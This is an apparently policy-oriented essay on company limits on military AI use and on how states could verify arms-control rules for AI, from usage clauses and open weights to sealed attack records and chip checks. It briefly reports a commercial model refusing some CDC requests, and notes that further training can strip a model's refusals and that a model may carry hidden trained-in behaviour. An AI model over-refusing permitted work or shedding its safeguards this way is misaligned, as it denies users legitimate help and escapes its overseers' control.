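The weapons clause in OpenAI's agreement adds little to existing rules because it applies only where another rule requires human control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons, so a later, looser version would not change the terms. But even the current version does not require a person to approve each attack. Google's clause is weaker still, because its wording, "should not", is only advisory. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said publicly that his employer "can't veto usage".

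OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It runs its models on cloud servers rather than installing them on weapons, and its own staff and software monitor how the military uses them. A drone could not use a cloud model after losing its radio link, but it could while the link was working. A cloud model could also assign targets to weapons that then attack by themselves. Whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect either use depends on how much of a classified operation its staff can see.

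The Pentagon accepted this arrangement even though it gives OpenAI more practical power to interrupt the military than Anthropic had. This suggests that the Pentagon objected more to a company telling it what it may not do than to the risk of a supplier switching off its software in battle, though it may also have trusted OpenAI more.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). According to DW, the terms allow "lawful operational use". The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complains that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about safeguards in these contracts. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell whether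 the other companies obtained any limits.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Companies have had more success enforcing their limits on foreign armed forces. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

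Microsoft could withdraw its services because the unit depended on servers that Microsoft ran. But journalists discovered the surveillance, and the company said it had checked its own business records without looking at the customer's files. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The withdrawal showed that a company will sometimes enforce a limit against an allied government's military, but it probably did little to stop the surveillance.

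### Open weights

A company loses this power if it releases a model's weights, the numbers learned during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. They can also train it further, which can remove its tendency to refuse certain requests. The developer can still attach a licence forbidding military use, but enforcing it would require discovering the breach and finding a court willing to act against a foreign army.

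In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an early version of Llama, a model made by the American company Meta. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. Meta also called the role of one outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI.

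Meta had a point about ChatBIT. It was a research project built on a small model, and the paper does not prove that any Chinese unit used it in operations. But a few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Its seemingly general rule against military use now had an exception for its own government.

Chinese companies' limits have been no more effective. DeepSeek banned military use "in any way" in the licence for some of its early models, then released its best-known model, R1, under a standard licence with no such restriction. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military procurement notices referred to DeepSeek's models, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used one to carry out support tasks autonomously. Procurement notices record what an army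 wants to buy, so they are weaker evidence of military use than a weapon in service. Still, nothing suggests that DeepSeek's earlier ban discouraged the buyers.

Open weights make usage policies a poor basis for a norm. Even if only one capable model is freely available and every other model has the strictest policy, an army can use the available one, though it may be less capable than the others.

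### The view from a state that distrusts the suppliers

Suppose a defence ministry in a middle-sized country distrusts Washington and is considering an American model for its intelligence analysts. It wants to know whether AI companies' limits on military use make it safer.

The ministry would first look to the limits for evidence of American conduct, but after 2026 it would find very little. The American government excluded the company that insisted on a firm limit and signed contracts with others on looser terms. Judge Lin's ruling shows that an American company can at least challenge its government in public and win. The ruling could not make the Pentagon honour the limit, however, and the ministry has no right to see the contracts that replaced it.

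A ministry that distrusted Beijing would have even less reason to rely on limits set by Chinese companies. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and no large Chinese AI company is known to have openly refused an army contract. Foreigners would have to assume that the government could override any promise such a company made to them about military use.

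The ministry would then have to consider how the limits could affect its own forces. Anthropic could not watch the Pentagon's use of Claude because the Pentagon had a special version on its own networks. The commercial version, which a less important customer might get, has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. According to the District Court, the commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A foreign army could not count on the same help, particularly in a war that Anthropic or the American government opposed.

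Companies have also cut off customers because of who they were. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by ending access for firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He presents this as defending America's lead in AI. That makes sense to an American audience, but it would confirm a distrustful government's suspicion that the supplier takes sides. Governments can order similar interruptions. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for several days while pressing it to negotiate with Russia.

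Even the Pentagon has doubted the security of its AI supply. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that its leaders were alarmed to discover how much they depended on Anthropic and how much they could lose. They responded by lining up eight other suppliers, all based in the United States and subject to American law. A foreign ministry with no legal power over the supplier and no domestic alternative has more reason to worry than the Pentagon, which was dealing with a company in its own country.

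Company limits can bind foreign customers more tightly than the developer state's own armed forces, even if the companies do not intend this, because the effect depends on who owns the servers and which government can punish the company. A treaty with the same effect would restrain weaker states and leave the leading state free, so states would distrust the motives behind it as well as the supply of AI.

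Both problems encourage governments to support AI developers at home. In January 2026, for example, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral to use its models on French-controlled infrastructure. A domestic supplier is less likely to cut off its own country's army on a foreign government's orders, but it cannot prevent another country's army from misusing AI.

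Few countries can afford to train a leading model. For the others, adapting an open-weight model is cheaper and addresses much of their distrust of foreign suppliers, since a company cannot switch off or monitor a copy it does not host. The model might still contain hidden behaviour that its developer trained into it, and the state would still need advanced chips, most of which American companies design and Washington sometimes bars from export. The developer's lack of control over open weights attracts distrustful states, but it also makes company limits on military use harder to enforce. A norm that discouraged open release to protect those limits would leave such states dependent on a supplier they fear.

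Domestic programmes also make a later agreement harder to reach, because each one adds a developer with its own policy and a government with more to lose from a restriction. But a state that no longer depends on Washington or Beijing may be less likely to see a rule as a way to keep it behind.

### Wording, precedent and the UN's work with industry

Company limits don't bind states, but they can still contribute to a norm between them. Diplomats need wording that engineers can apply, and the companies have tested several terms in negotiations with an army. The difference between "will not be used" and "should not be used" matters as much in a contract as the choice between "shall" and "should" did in Geneva. OpenAI's clause also illustrates a risk for treaty drafters, because a rule that applies only where national policy already requires human control lets each state set its own limit.

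The dispute is a mixed precedent. OpenAI says that several other leading developers generally share its opposition to using AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The Pentagon accepted language on both subjects from OpenAI and, reportedly, from Google. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the companies' founders and staff may be norm entrepreneurs, and governments that feel obliged to include such language may be acknowledging a standard. But the governments and companies involved are nearly all American. The surveillance limit protects a country's own citizens, which is more a matter of domestic law than of relations between states. Other companies also saw Anthropic lose its military business, and Anthropic's shareholders may not want that to happen again.

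A limit would carry more weight with foreign governments if a legislature adopted it, because the executive could not then avoid it by changing suppliers. Axios reports that Congress has stalled on the subject.

The United Nations has begun writing industry standards that do not depend on one company or country. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. Its voluntary guidelines are meant to give companies a common baseline and help governments buy military AI responsibly. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation have collaborated on the framework.

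UN authorship should reduce suspicion about the motives behind the framework, as joint drafting did for the cyber norms. But the three collaborators UNIDIR names are from the United States and Japan, and UNIDIR says that participation implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. A Chinese developer's participation would make the framework more useful to states that distrust Washington. At the summit, UNIDIR met researchers from Beijing's Tsinghua University, but the meeting was about how governments can build confidence in one another rather than about company conduct.

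The framework would have the most influence if governments wrote it into their purchasing contracts, because companies that wanted the business would then have to follow it. Buyers worried about losing access could also use contracts to protect themselves, for instance by requiring notice before a supplier cuts off a service, or a copy of the model that they can keep running. But a supplier that promised never to switch off its model could no longer respond to misuse by withdrawing service, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

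## How compliance could be checked

Governments can see even less of one another's military software than Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of Claude. If a state promised to keep autonomous targeting out of its drones, its rivals would have to believe it without being able to check. For other weapons, governments have often solved this problem through verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. They have counted missile silos from satellites and sent inspectors into chemical plants. Researchers have proposed several equivalents for military AI, but most have not been put into practice.

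### Why software is harder to check than missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check the measurements against an objective standard. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Some researchers study a neural network's internal structure to work out what it is doing, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

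*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. An inspector could see a drone's cameras, but they wouldn't show whether the drone can choose its own targets, because a remote pilot needs cameras too. To find out, the inspector would have to examine the drone's software, which might also reveal how to jam or deceive it.

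### How much an inspector may see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because the inspections needed to detect cheating can also reveal military weaknesses. Fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity, since a state could give its rival enough access to detect cheating in time to respond. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of access exposes cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage too tempting to pass up.

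After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq could not find a level of access that would satisfy weapons inspectors without endangering Saddam Hussein. To be sure that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, inspectors needed to visit Saddam's palaces and question the office that had concealed the programmes. The same office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended the programmes. American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

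Coe and Vaynman put the argument into a model in which one state may secretly arm and another watches. Without the discount they apply to future payoffs, their condition for a state to resist cheating is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, *G* is what the state gains from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

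Suppose that *S* is 5 and *G* is 20. For a battleship, which is slow and expensive to build, let *λ* be 0.1 and *k* be 1. The agreement then holds if the other side has at least an 11 per cent chance of noticing the work in each period. For targeting software, which is quicker and cheaper to build, let *λ* be 0.2 and *k* be 0.1. The required chance rises to 73 per cent. Even that figure is optimistic, because it depends on everyone finding out as soon as the effort succeeds, and finished software is easier to miss than a finished battleship. If the other side were no more likely to notice the finished software than the work on it, the required chance would be 78 per cent.

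The great powers were able to limit their battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections because construction took years and spies and newspapers could follow it. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch from civilian to military models and only inspectors could have tracked this. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

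The INF negotiators found a level of access that both sides could accept. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed an approach in which a sensor at one factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Military AI would need a similar test, one that lets inspectors answer a single question about a weapon's software without learning anything else.

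### A missile silo, a chemical plant and an armed drone

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms to examine how technology affects this problem. They consider how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If the two uses look alike, inspectors must look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

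| | Missile silo | Chemical plant | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling military from civilian use | Easy, because space rockets leave from large, well-known sites | Hard, because both use similar equipment | Hard, because many models look the same |
| Use in armed forces | A few strategic missions | A few specialised units | Many kinds of mission |
| Use in the economy | Narrow | Very wide | Wide |
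| Checks that states accepted | Satellites and other intelligence | Inspections, with limits to protect trade secrets | None on today's drones |

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers. The proposal failed partly because missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads, and the Soviet Union refused the inspections the United States wanted in order to tell them apart. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos and was building different rockets for space, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

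Vaynman and Volpe place drones in what they call a "dead zone", along with cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and satellites. The only agreement they find in that zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective verification. They expect AI to fall into it too and call the difficulties of controlling AI insurmountable.

That conclusion is less certain than their findings about existing weapons, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI usually does. Their distinction between military and civilian uses also does not quite fit a rule on autonomy. An inspector who finds a drone with a bomb rack knows that it is military but still has to determine whether it is permitted, and the same drone may be permitted one day and forbidden the next.

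### What a clean inspection proves

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous targeting, and 5 per cent of a state's several thousand drones break the rule. Inspectors choose 60 at random. The chance that all 60 comply is 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1 per cent of the drones broke the rule, the inspectors would have a 45 per cent chance with the same sample and would need to inspect about 300 drones to reach 95 per cent.

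These figures assume inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognised only half, their chance of finding a violation among the 60 drones would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. If they recognised one in ten, the chance would be 26 per cent.

If recognition were reliable, a clean result would be very reassuring. Suppose a rival government initially believed there was a 60 per cent chance that the state was complying and a 40 per cent chance that it had altered 5 per cent of its fleet. After 60 clean drones, the government should raise its estimate of the chance of compliance to 97 per cent.

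Now suppose that, after the inspectors leave, the state can send its drones a software update that adds autonomous targeting. A state that plans to do this will pass the inspection just as easily as one that does not, so a clean result should leave the rival's estimate at 60 per cent, below the two-thirds that restraint required in the earlier game of trust. This would be true even if the inspectors checked 600 drones, or all of them.

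More frequent visits would not help much either, because the state could store the update and leave every drone compliant until a war began. Inspectors could search for the update, but it might be on any military computer, and no government would let foreigners search them all. Scharre and Lamberth think continuous monitoring of software, or functions built permanently into hardware, might one day solve this, but they consider inspections a weak solution until then.

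One good reason to think cheating would be harder than this is that a commander would not want to rely on untested software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a state would struggle to hide large-scale development and testing of fully autonomous weapons. Their argument is weaker now because developers can do much of this work in simulation. If a treaty permitted target lock, a state could also test much of the same software openly.

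### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can prove a weapon has no autonomous mode, and propose checking after a particular attack whether a person controlled it. The two physicists developed the idea for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban.

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands given, the operator's hands on the controls and the identities of the operator and commander.
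2. Software converts this record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the record.
3. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. It sends them to another glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the records.
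5. If someone later questions the attack, the organisation asks for the record and computes its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record.

This largely avoids the conflict between detection and secrecy, because the organisation normally holds only meaningless strings of characters. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests that the organisation request records some months after an attack, when they would no longer help an enemy. It could choose attacks at random or respond to suspicions, for example if a drone had reacted faster than a person could or a swarm had split into more groups than its operators could have managed.

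A matching hash proves only that the record has not changed since the device sealed it. A state could stage the video, or let software issue commands in an operator's name. It could also leave glass boxes off some of its drones. If one of those drones carried out a suspicious strike, investigators would find no record of it, and the state could deny that the drone was its own.

Jamming can also leave gaps in the record of an attack. Altmann suggests that a drone that destroys itself in an attack should send its data to the control station beforehand. With the target lock used in Ukraine, these data could show that a person had marked the vehicle before the link failed, but not what the drone did afterwards. If the link failed earlier, there might be no record of anyone choosing a target. In a war with heavy jamming, so many records would be incomplete that a gap would be weak evidence of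 a violation.

Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for remotely operated weapons, but it might also be useful for software that recommends targets. A sealed record of each approval would show how long an officer spent on it and what information was on the screen. Officers who approved names after 20 seconds would find it hard to claim later that they had studied each case. The two physicists would also require commanders to have enough information to identify combatants without relying on a machine's assessment. This requirement would probably rule out much of what armies want from systems such as Maven.

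Gubrud and Altmann say in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should be enough to deter cheating. That seems premature, since Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test the system and study how a state might cheat. Nobody knows whether governments would hand over the records. Altmann also suggests a more modest start, in which states seal records voluntarily and a trusted intermediary holds the hashes. A government wrongly accused of an autonomous attack would then have a way to clear itself.

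### Limits on size, number and behaviour

Negotiators could restrict things that outsiders can see. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of states that fear attacks on people by swarms of small drones. A ban on autonomous ones would be hard to check, so the states could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

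The sampling calculation works again under such a rule, since a state cannot add bomb racks to thousands of drones with a software update. But armies would also have to give up drones with human pilots. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, but it is too late for one because around 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024. A ban on the smallest drones would also be easy to evade, as soldiers can attach explosives to civilian models.

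Limiting the number of weapons in a particular area may be more realistic. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons. It allowed inspections but restricted when and where they could take place, to protect military secrets. Two neighbouring states could similarly limit how many large armed drones they keep near their border. This would make a surprise attack harder, but it would not show whether people controlled the drones.

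States could also regulate how autonomous systems behave. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how uncrewed warships should act near other ships, which each navy could implement with its own software. Other navies could see whether a vessel kept its distance or gave a warning before it fired. Such a rule might prevent a patrolling drone from sinking a rival's warship, a kind of incident that the Shenzhen understanding seems to leave out.

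Vaynman and Volpe also favour rules on behaviour for AI, though they note that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules have a discouraging record in wartime. Early twentieth-century limits on what bombers could attack broke down once fighting became intense, as did the rules on submarine warfare. A rule for encounters between navies at peace has better prospects, because both sides want to avoid an accidental war and can watch each other every day.

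### Confidence-building without proof

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without necessarily limiting any weapon. Scharre and Lamberth recommend official talks and meetings between academics, with AI engineers present so that the rules diplomats draft make technical sense. Altmann would add exchanges of information about remotely controlled weapons, visits to bases and invitations to watch military exercises. The REAIM text from A Coruña includes some of these measures in voluntary form.

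Only these measures could easily include nuclear command systems, whose workings a rival cannot observe. The nuclear powers could describe to one another how an officer checks a computer's warning, or what happens if the officer does not answer. The others could not confirm the description, but it could still prevent a misunderstanding. A government that gave a false description would risk exposure by a defector or a leaked document.

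### Checks on computing hardware

The most detailed recent proposals concern the computers that train and run AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. A state would declare what its large data centres were doing. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declarations were true and accounted for all the computing in those centres, and that the state had no hidden large data centres.

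Researchers have proposed six largely independent ways to check whether states comply with rules on AI. Chips could log their own activity, or separate devices could intercept the data passing between them. A third method would use sensors to measure how much power the chips use, and trusted computers to repeat parts of the declared work and check that it produces the same result and needs that much power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which states could introduce fairly quickly. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology for the first three.

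Such checks might help verify a limit on large models specialised for war, for example by showing that a developer had not trained its models on weapons data. They would not detect a drone's targeting program, because small-scale AI is often enough for a narrow military task, as Baker and colleagues note. They would also have trouble with general-purpose models. Claude had many civilian uses before the Pentagon connected it to Maven, and checks on how Anthropic trained it would not have shown what officers later did with it.

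*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without requiring a processor that both sides trust. This matters because neither the United States nor China would want to rely on a monitoring chip that the other had designed. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready for use.

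*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which is closer to current policy, examines how the United States could check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are doing. It suggests that the same methods might later support international agreements. The methods would detect violations but not prevent them. They would also confirm buyers' distrust of American chip supply, because the US government could monitor the buyers' computers while its own remained closed to inspection. An international agreement would need to apply the same checks to American and Chinese data centres.

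Research on checking compliance concentrates on very large civilian projects. The main scheme for checking human control of weapons dates from 2013 and remains untested. The proposals would cover different military uses.

| Method | Armed drones | Software that recommends targets | Nuclear warning and launch | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Attacks made over a working link | Possibly, if they include approvals | Unlikely, because of secrecy | No |
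| Limits on size or number | Yes, but not their software | No | No | No |
| Rules on behaviour | Encounters that others can observe | No | No | No |
| Confidence-building measures | Information and visits | Descriptions of procedures | Descriptions of procedures | Descriptions of safeguards |
| Checks on computing hardware | No | Only when it needs very large data centres | No | Training and large-scale use, once the technology works |

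### Rules that have lasted without inspections

Governments often accept rules even when nobody checks compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. This shows that states will sign such agreements, but not that they keep them. Gubrud and Altmann cite three that states regularly respect: the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth add the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using poison gas, which most states have obeyed even though it has no formal verification.

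Low military value made blinding lasers easy to give up, but it cannot explain why armies have sometimes refrained from using gas, which at least forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation does more than law to restrain armies at war. Germany killed people with gas on a huge scale in the Second World War but never used it against a power that could retaliate in kind.

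A victim can retaliate for a violation only if it knows that one happened. Doctors can recognise gas injuries and the wounds from expanding bullets, but an autonomous strike leaves no injury that shows it was autonomous. An army that suspected a violation could not be sure, so its enemy would have less reason to fear retaliation. Autonomy is also more useful than expanding bullets, so there is more to gain from cheating. The bans on gas and expanding bullets that had no inspections are therefore weak precedents for a ban on autonomous armed drones.

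They are better precedents for a norm of keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. A state would gain little by breaking that norm, so its rivals have less need to check compliance, which none of the proposed methods could do reliably.

Even good evidence of cheating may not lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to keep negotiations going. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the other state punishes any cheating it detects. If punishment is uncertain, better monitoring deters less than the model predicts. A reluctant government could easily use ambiguous evidence about software as an excuse not to act.

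Politics also affects whether states accept inspections. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Both governments would have to accept more intrusion for AI than they currently accept for nuclear weapons. However, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control between adversaries possible.

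In war, armies can inspect enemy weapons without consent by recovering them, as Ukraine did with Russia's V2U drone. Examining a crashed drone might show that its software could recognise and attack soldiers by itself, which would help to expose violations of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But the software might not survive the crash, and a government that relied on captured weapons would discover violations only once it was at war.
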